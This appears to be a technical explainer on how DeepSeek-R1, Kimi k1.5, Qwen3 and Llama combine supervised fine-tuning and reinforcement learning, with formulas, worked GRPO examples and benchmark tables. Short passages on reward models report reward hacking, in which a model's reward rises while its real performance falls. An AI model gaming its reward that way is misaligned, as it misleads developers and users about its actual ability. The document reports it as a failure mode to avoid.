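# How DeepSeek-R1, Kimi k1.5, Qwen3 and the Llama models order their post-training stages, and why

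## What supervised fine-tuning, rejection sampling and reinforcement learning each do to a model

A large language model begins as a base model, a neural network trained on trillions of tokens of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). A base model continues whatever text it receives, but it does not reliably answer questions, follow instructions or stop when it has finished. Developers turn it into a usable assistant or reasoning model through post-training, which relies on two kinds of method. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example answers token by token. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own answers, a program or a second model scores them, and training raises the probability of the answers that score well.

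In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning (RL) alone. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its accuracy on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But DeepSeek trained its main model, DeepSeek-R1, with both RL and two stages of supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Moonshot AI's Kimi k1.5, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Meta's Llama models also combine the two methods. If RL is enough to teach reasoning, it is odd that nearly every developer adds SFT. Part of the explanation is that the two methods are mathematically more similar than their names suggest.

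### Learning from examples

SFT minimises the following loss, where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ an example answer from the dataset $\mathcal{D}$, and $\theta$ the model's weights:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)\right]$$

Each step of supervised fine-tuning makes every token of the example a little more likely, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The loss doesn't depend on whether the answer is right, so training reinforces mistakes in the example in the same way as everything else.

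The training examples can come from people, the model itself or a stronger model. Training a weaker "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" is called distillation. In on-policy distillation, the student generates the answers and learns to match the teacher's probabilities at each token.

For reasoning models, the useful examples are long chains of thought, which are written reasoning traces, often thousands of tokens long, that precede the answer. People rarely write out their reasoning this way. *DeepSeek-R1* points out that human answers often omit explicit reflection and verification, which a reasoning model needs. Developers therefore tend to get the traces from other models. A small SFT stage on these traces before RL is called a cold start, and it is meant to set the form of the reasoning.

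### Learning from scores

RL needs a score instead of an example. Outcome RL scores only the final result. A program compares the number at the end of a solution with the known answer, or runs the submitted code against tests. Nathan Lambert, in *The Rise of Reasoning Models*, a lecture from his course on post-training, gives the example of finding the sum of all primes below 20, where an answer of 77 earns a reward of 1.

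No rule can reliably score an essay or an explanation of opportunity cost, so developers use a reward model, which is a model trained to score answers. It usually learns from pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked the better one. Reward models make errors, and RL can train a model to exploit them, so that its score rises but its answers don't improve. This is called reward hacking, and to avoid it DeepSeek did not use neural reward models for reasoning tasks.

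The RL literature calls the model a policy, $\pi_\theta$, and RL maximises the average reward $r$ of the answers $a$ that the policy samples. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, write the basic policy gradient as

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\, r(x,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid x)\right]$$

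The last factor is the direction of weight change that makes answer $a$ more likely. SFT would move the weights in the same direction if $a$ were in its dataset. The reward scales the step, and a negative reward reverses its direction.

Raw rewards make this gradient noisy, so practical algorithms compare each reward with a baseline. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), for years the standard choice, trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict the reward. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), drops that network. It samples a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt and measures each against the others:

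$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The advantage $A_i$ then replaces the reward for every token of answer $i$. The full objective also limits how much one update can change a probability, and the original version penalizes drift from a reference model.

Suppose the model writes 16 answers (the group size DeepSeek used for R1) and 4 are correct. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each correct answer then scores (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong answer scores (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. Every step in an answer gets that answer's score, so the method also rewards pointless detours in correct answers and penalizes sound steps in wrong ones.

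### Rejection sampling drops the negative half

Rejection sampling means drawing several answers from a model and keeping only those that pass a check or score best. Rejection-sampled SFT is SFT on the kept answers. *DeepSeekMath* expresses each method's gradient as an average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ times a coefficient. For SFT, the coefficient is always 1. For rejection-sampled SFT, it is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. For GRPO, it is the advantage, ignoring the drift penalty.

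So fine-tuning on the 4 correct answers pushes the weights in the same direction as GRPO's positive term, at a different strength, and ignores the other 12. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), like GRPO, lowers the probability of worse answers as well as raising that of better ones. It trains on pairs of better and worse answers, but in its original form it does not sample new answers during training.

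The coefficients also differ in how they treat easy and hard prompts:

| Correct answers out of 16 | GRPO: each correct answer | GRPO: each wrong answer | Rejection-sampled SFT: each correct answer | Rejection-sampled SFT: each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to train on | 0 | none to train on | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 1 | 0 |
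| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 | 1 | 0 |
| 16 | 0 | none | 1 | none |

GRPO gives a large weight to a prompt's only correct answer and no weight to prompts the model always solves. Rejection-sampled SFT instead favors the easiest prompts, which dominate the dataset unless someone caps the number of answers per prompt. In *Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026), 34 of the 100 prompts were hard, but they produced only 595 of the 7,961 correct answers. *Aletheia* (2026), a study of models that judge code, found that training on every correct answer gave a score of 51.2, while a limit of five per group raised it to 67.2.

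The methods also differ in how recent their training data is. GRPO is on-policy, or nearly so, which means the current version of the model writes the answers it trains on. Rejection-sampled SFT usually samples its answers once and trains on them for several passes. In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) derive it as a form of RL whose sampling policy stays frozen during each round. They chose this approach because sampling new answers after every update takes a lot of compute with a very large model.

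Experimental results differ on how much this matters. Xiong and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model on correct answers alone and, separately, with GRPO, drawing new answers at each iteration. Training on correct answers alone reached an average of 52.3% on three benchmarks, and GRPO reached 56.3%. A variant that also trained only on correct answers, but used PPO's corrections for slightly stale data, reached 56.1%. The runs that used only correct answers improved faster at first, but then the model's answers became less varied, exploration dwindled, and GRPO overtook them.

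Chaudhry found a wider gap on a synthetic counting task with a 4-billion-parameter model. GRPO beat rejection-sampled SFT by 8 to 11 points on the same prompts, even though Chaudhry searched for good SFT settings over 27 runs and did no such search for GRPO. The base model generated all the SFT data once, before training. When the improving model generated new data in each of three rounds, SFT closed 3.2 points of a 10.9-point gap. Stale data therefore explains some of GRPO's lead, but GRPO refreshed its data 300 times, so the test doesn't show how much of the remaining gap comes from training on wrong answers. *DeepSeekMath* also reported that GRPO beat a method that trained only on correct answers from fresh samples, but GRPO used graded scores from a reward model and the other method used a right-or-wrong rule, so the two differed in more than their use of wrong answers. Moonshot AI ran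 a similar test for Kimi k1.5.

Chaudhry and *DeepSeekMath* both found that RL made models more reliable without widening the range of problems they could solve. Given 64 attempts per problem, Chaudhry's base model solved 98.0% of a 100-problem sample, and the GRPO models solved 95.7 to 96.7%. In *DeepSeekMath*, RL made the majority answer correct more often, but did not raise the chance that at least one of many samples was correct. Neither experiment used RL on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, and Lambert still lists it as an open question whether RL discovers new abilities or draws out those learned in pre-training.

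### Why a cold start can matter

If all 16 answers fail or all 16 succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the compute used to generate the answers is wasted. Many developers discard such groups. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), the report on a vision-language model for robots, masks them out of the update, and the GRPO variant in *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) admits only groups with at least one right and one wrong answer. Lambert says a common precaution is to sample each prompt before training starts and keep those the model solves roughly 20 to 80% of the time.

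For a model that solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance that a group of 16 answers contains a correct one is $1-(1-p)^{16}$. This is under 2% at a success rate of 0.1%, about 15% at 1%, and about 81% at 10%. A cold start that lifts the success rate from 1% to 10% makes more than five times as many groups usable for the same amount of sampling. SFT can do this because it can train on answers that the model would practically never have written.

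Some of the accuracy gain may come from learning the answer format. In Chaudhry's experiment, the base model stated its answer on an answer line in only 77% of samples. A control run that rewarded the format and ignored correctness raised average sampled accuracy from 42.5% to 60.3%, while accuracy on the model's single most likely answer fell from 67.3% to 63.7%. This was one run with one random seed, but it fits how developers describe cold starts. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* describes its few tens of thousands of reasoning traces as a way to activate a thinking format, and leaves the reasoning itself to RL. *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) also reports that a stronger cold start led to a stronger model after RL.

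The argument against a cold start is that its examples can narrow the model's search. DeepSeek skipped SFT for R1-Zero because it hypothesized that human reasoning patterns would limit exploration. The arithmetic above also favors a cold start less as base models improve, since a model that already succeeds one time in ten needs little help. Lambert notes that RL for reasoning seems to have become workable only with base models from about 2024 onwards.

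### Continuing from the RL model, or restarting from the base

Suppose a developer has finished an RL stage and wants to do another round of SFT. The developer can use the RL checkpoint, which is the model's saved weights, in two ways.

After RL, a developer can keep fine-tuning the RL checkpoint, so further training starts with everything RL changed in the weights, good and bad. Alternatively, the developer can restart from the base model. The RL model generates a large set of answers, rejection sampling filters them, and SFT trains the base model on the answers that remain. This distills the RL model into the base model it came from, and only text passes between them. Restarting therefore discards any odd habits the filter catches, but also any skills the sampled text doesn't show.

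Singh and colleagues restarted from the base model in every round, which gave similar scores on the trained task to continuing from the previous model and much better transfer to other tasks. *Reasoning-Enhanced Self-Training for Long-Form Personalized Text Generation* (2025) also favours restarting, since a model that continued from an SFT checkpoint reached only 96% of the performance of one that began from the base. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* also returns to an earlier checkpoint, on a larger scale. Its RL model generated about a million filtered reasoning examples, and the developers trained the pre-RL checkpoint on them because further tuning of the RL model "would carry over its narrow end-of-RL distribution". This is their stated reason, not a measured result. The measured comparisons are older or come from a different kind of task, and neither started with a model that had just finished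 a long run of outcome RL.

### The ancestry, before 2025

Current post-training recipes combine supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning, which both predate reasoning models. OpenAI's InstructGPT set the classic order in 2022: SFT on human-written answers, then training a reward model on human preferences, then PPO against that reward model. Each stage built on the one before.

Alternating between generating answers and training on them comes from expert iteration, a 2017 method. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) describes the two steps as a search procedure that gets better answers from the model than it gives unaided, followed by supervised learning that trains the model to produce such answers directly. In ReST (Reinforced Self-Training, 2023), the search is plain sampling plus a reward filter. Singh and colleagues modified ReST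 to restart training from the base model each round. They found that gains shrank after a couple of rounds, possibly because the model was overfitting a small set of training problems.

*Llama 2* (2023) combined rejection sampling with PPO. Its early chat versions used only rejection-sampled SFT, while later ones applied PPO to the resulting checkpoint and then sampled again. Rejection-sampled SFT did not fully replace RL, at least in small models. *Echo Chamber* (2025) ran expert iteration with restarts on a 150-million-parameter model and found that it consistently trailed PPO.

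### Three arrangements

The recipes since January 2025 fall into three arrangements. One is end-to-end RL, which applies RL directly to the base model, with no SFT at any stage. It depends entirely on the base model's own successes, and the reasoning takes whatever form happens to earn reward.

SFT then RL keeps InstructGPT's order. The supervised stage raises the starting success rate and fixes the format, and RL has the last word.

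Alternating recipes return to SFT after an RL stage and usually run RL again afterwards. *OneReason Technical Report* (2026), which covers a recommendation model, argues that a model trained with GRPO learns too little from rare correct answers and tends to forget them between updates. Its recipe therefore collects those answers and trains the model on them directly, but the extra SFT did not always improve the accuracy of the model's top recommendation. *Kwai Keye-VL 1.5 Technical Report* (2025) reports that a round of rejection-sampled SFT followed by a second RL phase raised the model's average mathematics score from 60.37 with direct RL to 62.24, although the longer recipe also gave the model more training.

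## DeepSeek-R1-Zero: reinforcement learning with no supervised stage

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a test of end-to-end RL on a very large model. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters, using only outcome RL. The company described the run in a January 2025 preprint, *DeepSeek-R1*, which it later revised, adding detail and changing some scores. *Nature* published the paper in September 2025 (volume 645, pages 633–638, according to Nature Asia).

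### The training run

DeepSeek prompted the model to write its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another, but gave no other guidance on how to reason. The reward was an equally weighted sum of an accuracy reward for a correct final result and a format reward for keeping the reasoning inside its tags. DeepSeek left proofs out of the mathematics questions because their correctness is hard to determine.

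At each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, and GRPO updated the weights using those 512 answers. The run lasted 10,400 steps, for a total of about 5.3 million answers. DeepSeek says this was 1.6 passes through its questions, which implies a pool of about 208,000. However, its table of RL data lists only about 80,000 reasoning prompts. The run used 512 Nvidia H800 GPUs for about 198 hours. DeepSeek estimates the cost at $202,000, assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour and excluding the base model's pre-training.

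GRPO penalizes a model for drifting from a reference model. A fixed reference would have kept R1-Zero close to it over thousands of steps, so DeepSeek replaced the reference with the current model every 400 steps. DeepSeek also raised the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, and accuracy and answer length both jumped at that point.

The late jump in answer length came after DeepSeek's engineers doubled the length limit, though DeepSeek describes the growth as "driven solely by intrinsic adaptation". The higher limit may also help explain the best-known detail of the run, the model's habit of writing "wait" and then rechecking its work. The word was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000, around when the limit doubled. DeepSeek also counted ten reflective words, such as "mistake" and "verify", and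 found that their count rose five- to sevenfold over the run. Such counts rise as answers get longer, even if the model reflects no more often per page.

### Why DeepSeek skipped SFT and neural reward models

DeepSeek hypothesized that human reasoning patterns limit exploration because it worried that a model trained to copy people can do no better than its examples. R1-Zero shows that RL can produce large gains without a supervised stage, but it does not show that SFT would have hurt. To show that, DeepSeek would have needed a second run that began with SFT on human-written solutions and then used the same RL budget.

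DeepSeek had more direct evidence against neural reward models, though from a different kind of task. When it trained a model against its helpfulness reward model, the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, fell. DeepSeek expected the same reward hacking in a long reasoning run, and retraining the reward model to counter it would have taken more compute and complicated the pipeline. DeepSeek also tried process reward models, which score individual steps of a solution, but found it hard to define a step and harder to decide whether one was correct.

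DeepSeek reports that a language model can grade short answers reliably when it has the correct answer to compare them with. But it objects to using models to score quality without such a reference, as is usual in writing and open conversation.

### What the run gave, and what it did not

At the end of training, R1-Zero scored 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, or 86.7% with a majority vote over several answers. Its accuracy on the hardest of the five difficulty levels in MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, rose from about 55% to about 90%.

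R1-Zero's AIME 2024 score could partly reflect memorization, because the base model's training data runs to July 2024, after the exam. DeepSeek removed text that shared ten-word sequences with test questions, but it concedes that this filter misses paraphrases. The 2024 Chinese high school olympiad (CNMO) is a better check because it took place after the data cutoff, and R1-Zero scored 88.1% on it.

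DeepSeek-V3 makes a useful comparison. It has the same base model as R1-Zero but went through conventional post-training.

| Benchmark | What it tests | V3-Base | V3 | R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | competition mathematics | 15.6 (start of RL) | 39.2 | 77.9 |
| CNMO 2024 | competition mathematics | not reported | 43.2 | 88.1 |
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science | not reported | 59.1 | 75.8 |
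| LiveCodeBench | competitive programming | not reported | 36.2 | 50.0 |
| IF-Eval | following format instructions | 58.6 | 86.1 | 46.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | open-ended answers, judged by a model | not reported | 70.0 | 24.7 |
| Aider-Polyglot | editing code in several languages | not reported | 49.6 | 12.2 |

R1-Zero leads on tasks that resemble its training questions and have results a program can check. Elsewhere it falls far behind V3. On IF-Eval it scored 12 points below the base model, so RL on reasoning seems to have weakened its ability to follow instructions. Its poor Aider result is more surprising because the model programs well. Aider requires edits in a strict format, which may explain part of the failure.

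R1-Zero's output was also unpleasant to read. It mixed English and Chinese in a single chain of thought, and after thousands of tokens of reasoning, its summary gave only the final answer. The reward did not discourage either problem. DeepSeek attributes the language mixing to the base model's training data, which is mostly in English and Chinese.

The method also depended on the base model. DeepSeek first tried it on a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model (one that uses only some of its weights for each token), and neither improved meaningfully on AIME. Both began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. Substantial gains appeared only with models of 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters.

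### Did RL create the ability or select it?

V3-Base gets 15.6% of AIME answers right before any RL, so it already has some capacity to solve such problems. DeepSeek concedes that the model saw a large volume of reasoning traces in pre-training, and that some of the web pages it trained on contained many answers written by OpenAI models. The company says it did not add such text deliberately. It also says this exposure lets the base model produce plausible solutions, and RL can then identify and reinforce the good ones.

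To address the suspicion that R1-Zero had only recovered reasoning copied from other models, DeepSeek ran the same kind of training on Qwen2-Math-7B. Alibaba released that model in August 2024, a month before OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model. After about 10,000 updates, the trained model scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME and 18.1% on the 2025 AIME, compared with 7.9% and 4.6% for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version. This result makes it unlikely that RL needs o1-style traces in the pre-training data. It cannot show that the solutions were new to the base model, which had trained heavily on mathematics.

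Researchers test that with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. For a single problem, pass@k is given by the earlier formula for a group of 16 answers, with $k$ in place of 16.

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 2% of the time. Its pass@1 is 2%, and its pass@256 is over 99%. If RL raises the success rate to 90% on the first problem and lowers it to zero on the second, pass@1 rises to 45% but pass@256 falls to 50%.

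In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern across open models of up to 32 billion parameters. The RL-trained versions solved more problems at $k=1$, but the base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of samples, in mathematics, code and visual reasoning. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the set than its RL-trained counterpart at $k=128$. In a separate training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell. *DeepSeekMath* and Chaudhry had reported similar limits, and Alibaba later reported that RL left one Qwen3 model's pass@64 unchanged.

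Yue and colleagues conclude that RL makes existing solutions more likely and adds no new ones. As evidence, they measured perplexity, which is how improbable a text is under a model. The RL model's solutions had a perplexity under the base model typical of the base model's own output, though the test covered only two AIME problems. Distillation gave a different result, as a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's outputs beat its base model at every $k$ they tried.

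One reply is that the measure counts correct answers reached through bad reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers below 1,000, so a model given many attempts can reach the right one by chance. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, therefore counted an answer only if its reasoning was also correct. On this measure, a 32-billion-parameter RL model stayed ahead of its base model at every number of attempts $k$ up to 1,024.

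They also explain how a reward for final answers can improve reasoning it never inspects. Let $p_c$ be the chance that the model reasons correctly, $\alpha$ the chance that correct reasoning ends in the right answer, and $\beta$ the chance that faulty reasoning does. With large groups, the average GRPO advantages are

$$\text{correct reasoning: } \frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \qquad \text{faulty reasoning: } \frac{-p_c(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

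where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If $p_c=0.2$, $\alpha=0.9$ and $\beta=0.1$, correct reasoning gets about +1.46 on average and faulty reasoning about −0.36. As long as $\alpha$ exceeds $\beta$, training favors sound reasoning. Wen and colleagues think that even V3-Base reaches right answers by faulty routes too often, and they blame this for R1-Zero's mixed languages and poor readability. DeepSeek's simpler explanation, a bilingual base model and a reward indifferent to language, fits the mixing at least as well.

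The guessing objection weakens Yue and colleagues' mathematics results but does not refute them. Wen and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter model to grade the reasoning, although they checked its reliability by hand. Yue and colleagues read solutions themselves and found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 very hard grade-school problems that the base model had solved at least once, and for 5 of 6 hard AIME problems. Guessing also explains little of their code results, because a program must pass every test. However, the evidence on code conflicts, since Wen and colleagues cite another group whose RL model kept its lead on LiveCodeBench with many samples.

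Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that pass@k falls but attribute the fall to continued training on problems the model can already solve. If a model solves a problem one time in eight, its pass@256 on that problem is already almost exactly 100%. Most updates in a standard run go to such problems. Further training on them cannot raise their pass@256, but it can make the model's answers more alike and eliminate rare solutions to other problems. In their run on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model, the last 15 of 20 passes through the data raised average pass@1 on two benchmarks only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 dropped from 75.2% to 70.6%.

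Chen and colleagues then followed the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during ordinary RL, but the model stopped solving a larger number that it had once solved, so the total fell. Failing all 256 attempts does not prove that the base model could not solve a problem, since a model with a 0.1% success rate would do so 77% of the time. They address this sampling noise in an appendix, and another experiment further supports their claim. When they trained only on problems with no correct answer among eight samples, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

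That result seems to contradict GRPO, which gives zero advantage to every answer in a group when all of them are wrong. Chen and colleagues instead gave each wrong answer a reward of −1 and did not subtract the group's mean. The update then lowers the probability of the wrong answers the model keeps writing and shifts it to other answers. A method they built on this idea raised pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 53.3% to 63.3%, or three more problems out of 30. However, its single-attempt accuracy (pass@1) on OlympiadBench, another mathematics benchmark, was 37.1%, compared with 39.6% for GRPO.

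*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) similarly finds the losses among problems the base model rarely solves. With few samples, RL can settle on a wrong approach before sampling the right one. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) addresses problems where no sample succeeds, and argues that a curriculum can overcome the base model's limits.

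The disagreement is partly about what it means for a model to be able to solve a problem. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) observes that the chance of completing a long solution shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. If a model gets each of 50 steps right 80% of the time, and one mistake spoils the answer, it succeeds about once in 70,000 attempts. If RL raises the rate to 95% per step, the model succeeds about once in 13. The problem has become solvable in practice without RL teaching the model any new kind of step. Yue and colleagues note that with an astronomically large $k$, even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution, so any boundary on what a model can solve depends on how many attempts it is allowed.

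Experiments on smaller open models show fairly consistently that standard RL makes a model much more reliable at finding solutions it could already reach, but loses some rare ones. It is less certain whether RL also adds a meaningful number of new solutions. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, calls the debate unresolved and suggests that RL may unlock new behavior near the edge of what the base model can do. These experiments don't settle the question for R1-Zero, which was far larger than the models tested. Settling it would require comparing R1-Zero's pass@k curve with V3-Base's.

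If RL mostly selects among solutions the model can already produce, SFT on traces from a stronger model can supply solutions that RL would rarely find. DeepSeek's own comparison favors this approach. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 47.0% on the 2024 AIME after large-scale RL alone and 72.6% after SFT on R1's outputs.

At the start of 2025, DeepSeek used R1-Zero, rather than an outside teacher, to write long chains of thought for R1's cold start, the supervised stage that opens its post-training. R1-Zero, which had no supervised stage itself, answered thousands of reasoning prompts several times each, and DeepSeek kept the traces that were correct and readable. Human annotators and DeepSeek-V3 then helped turn these traces into conversational reasoning in a single language.

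## DeepSeek-R1: two supervised stages and two reinforcement learning stages

DeepSeek wanted its main model, DeepSeek-R1, to reason as well as R1-Zero while also writing readably, following instructions and handling requests that no program can check. The recipe starts from the same base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and has four stages:

1. Cold start: SFT on thousands of long chains of thought.
2. Reasoning RL: outcome RL on mathematics, code, science and logic, with an added reward for staying in one language.
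3. Large-scale SFT: training on about 800,000 examples, most of them answers sampled from the model that reasoning RL produced.
4. General RL: 1,700 more steps of RL, the last 400 of which add rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness.

*DeepSeek-R1* reports test scores for the checkpoints after the cold start (Dev1), reasoning RL (Dev2) and large-scale SFT (Dev3), and for the finished model. In ArenaHard, a model judges answers to open-ended questions. SimpleQA tests recall of obscure facts, and C-Eval consists of multiple-choice exam questions in Chinese.

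| Benchmark | R1-Zero | Dev1 (cold start) | Dev2 (reasoning RL) | Dev3 (large-scale SFT) | R1 (general RL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| Codeforces rating | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
| Aider-Polyglot | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
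| IF-Eval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| SimpleQA | 30.3 | 17.8 | 28.2 | 24.9 | 30.1 |
| C-Eval | 92.8 | 85.7 | 91.9 | 86.4 | 91.8 |

### The cold start

DeepSeek calls the motive for the cold start "primarily product-driven". It says users find reasoning more intuitive and engaging when it reads like first-person thought, and hard to follow when it mixes languages. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid pronouns, whereas R1 more often writes "I". DeepSeek warns that this style, which comes from engineering choices and not from any human-like intelligence, may lead users to trust the model too much.

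DeepSeek filtered R1-Zero's traces with a program that compared the mathematical answers with known ones, and with simple rules that removed repetitive or mixed-language traces. Human annotators rewrote some traces in a conversational style. DeepSeek then gave a language model those rewrites as examples, prompted it to rewrite more traces in the same way, and had people check the results.

DeepSeek-V3 did much of the remaining cleaning. It translated each chain of thought into the language of the question. It also replaced R1-Zero's bare final answers with readable solutions, following a prompt to stay faithful to the trace and add no new reasoning.

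DeepSeek collected 5,151 problems from Codeforces and 2,504 from AtCoder, both competitive programming sites. Neither site publishes its test cases, so DeepSeek had an older model, DeepSeek-V2.5, write programs that generated test inputs. DeepSeek then discarded the tests that correct submissions failed and, from the rest, selected tests that exposed errors in incorrect submissions.

The resulting SFT stage was very small. DeepSeek trained V3-Base for two or three passes over the data in batches of 128, so if the dataset had 5,000 examples, each pass would take about 40 updates.

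Dev1 scored 59.0% on AIME, 19 points below R1-Zero, and DeepSeek attributes the gap to the small dataset. But Dev1 was trained from V3-Base, not from R1-Zero, and V3-Base scored 15.6% when R1-Zero's training began. Fine-tuning on a few thousand rewritten traces therefore produced about 70% of the AIME gain that R1-Zero made in 10,400 RL steps. The comparison is loose because the 15.6% was measured with R1-Zero's prompt format, but it shows that SFT can pass on reasoning with little data once another model has learned it.

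Dev1 even beat R1-Zero on competitive programming. It scored 73.3% on medium-difficulty LiveCodeBench problems, compared with R1-Zero's 58.8%, and 23.2% on hard ones, compared with 17.1%. Better formatting is unlikely to explain much of this, since R1-Zero already solved 98% of the easy problems under the same scoring. The curated programming problems may have helped.

The cold start also had costs. Dev1 scored 17.8% on SimpleQA, below even the base model's 20.1%, and its Aider score fell to 6.7%.

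### Reasoning RL and the language reward

The next stage continued from Dev1 and largely repeated R1-Zero's training. The length limit, however, stayed at 32,768 tokens throughout.

DeepSeek also set an unusually loose limit on how far each update could go. GRPO computes the ratio of an answer's probability under the updated model to its probability under the model that generated it. An answer with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once this ratio exceeds $1+\varepsilon$, and an answer with a negative advantage stops once it falls below $1-\varepsilon$. PPO commonly uses an $\varepsilon$ of 0.2, but DeepSeek used 10. An answer with a positive advantage could therefore become 11 times as likely before the limit took effect. For answers with a negative advantage, the limit was −9, which had no effect because a ratio of probabilities can't be negative. DeepSeek says that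 a lower $\varepsilon$ cuts off the gradient for many tokens and hurts performance, while a higher one can make training unstable.

The main addition was a reward for language consistency:

$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{number of words in the target language}}{\text{number of words}}$$

The language consistency reward is the fraction of words in the chain of thought that are in the target language. For example, a 1,000-word chain of thought for an English question gets a reward of 0.95 if 50 of its words are Chinese. DeepSeek added this number directly to the other rewards.

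GRPO's normalization can enlarge the effect of a 0.05 difference in language reward, even though the accuracy reward is 0 or 1. Suppose all 16 answers to a question are correct, and 8 earn a language reward of 1.00 while the other 8 earn 0.95. The standard deviation of the rewards is 0.025, so the advantages are +1 and −1, about as large as if half the answers were right and half wrong. When accuracy does split evenly like that, the standard deviation is about 0.5, and the same language difference shifts the advantage by only about 0.1. The language reward therefore has the most influence on questions the model always gets right or always gets wrong, where accuracy alone gives no training signal.

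DeepSeek tested the reward on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that it had distilled from R1, training it with and without the reward for about 5,000 steps. The share of words in the right language gradually fell without the reward and stayed stable with it. The reward left mathematics scores about the same and slightly lowered coding scores. DeepSeek accepted the lower coding scores because people prefer readable reasoning. The supplement to the *Nature* version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), plots the share on a scale from 0.86 to 1.00, so the model seems to have kept at least 86% of its words in the right language even without the reward.

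This is one of the few controlled comparisons in DeepSeek's paper, but it covers one model about a hundredth of R1's size, and DeepSeek reports no repeat runs. It therefore gives little idea of how much the reward lowered R1's performance.

Comparing Dev1 with Dev2 gives the table's clearest evidence of what reasoning RL does, because Dev2 continues from Dev1's weights. Scores rose by 15 points on AIME, 16 on CNMO and 19 on Aider. On MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge and reasoning across many subjects, the score rose from 74.1% to 83.8%. The IF-Eval score barely changed, the AlpacaEval score rose by about 6 points, and the ArenaHard score fell by about 4. DeepSeek concludes that reasoning RL greatly improves the model's reasoning but has little effect on how much users like its answers.

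Dev2 kept the instruction-following skill it had gained from the cold start, whereas R1-Zero ended RL 12 points below its base model on IF-Eval. The cold start may explain the difference, but Dev2 probably also had much less RL than R1-Zero, so the skill had less time to erode.

### Large-scale SFT, from the base model again

DeepSeek then used the model from reasoning RL to write a much larger dataset. It sampled several answers to each prompt and kept only the correct ones. Reasoning RL had used only questions whose answers a rule could check. DeepSeek now added questions for which DeepSeek-V3 compared the model's answer with a reference. DeepSeek also removed chains of thought that contained mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code.

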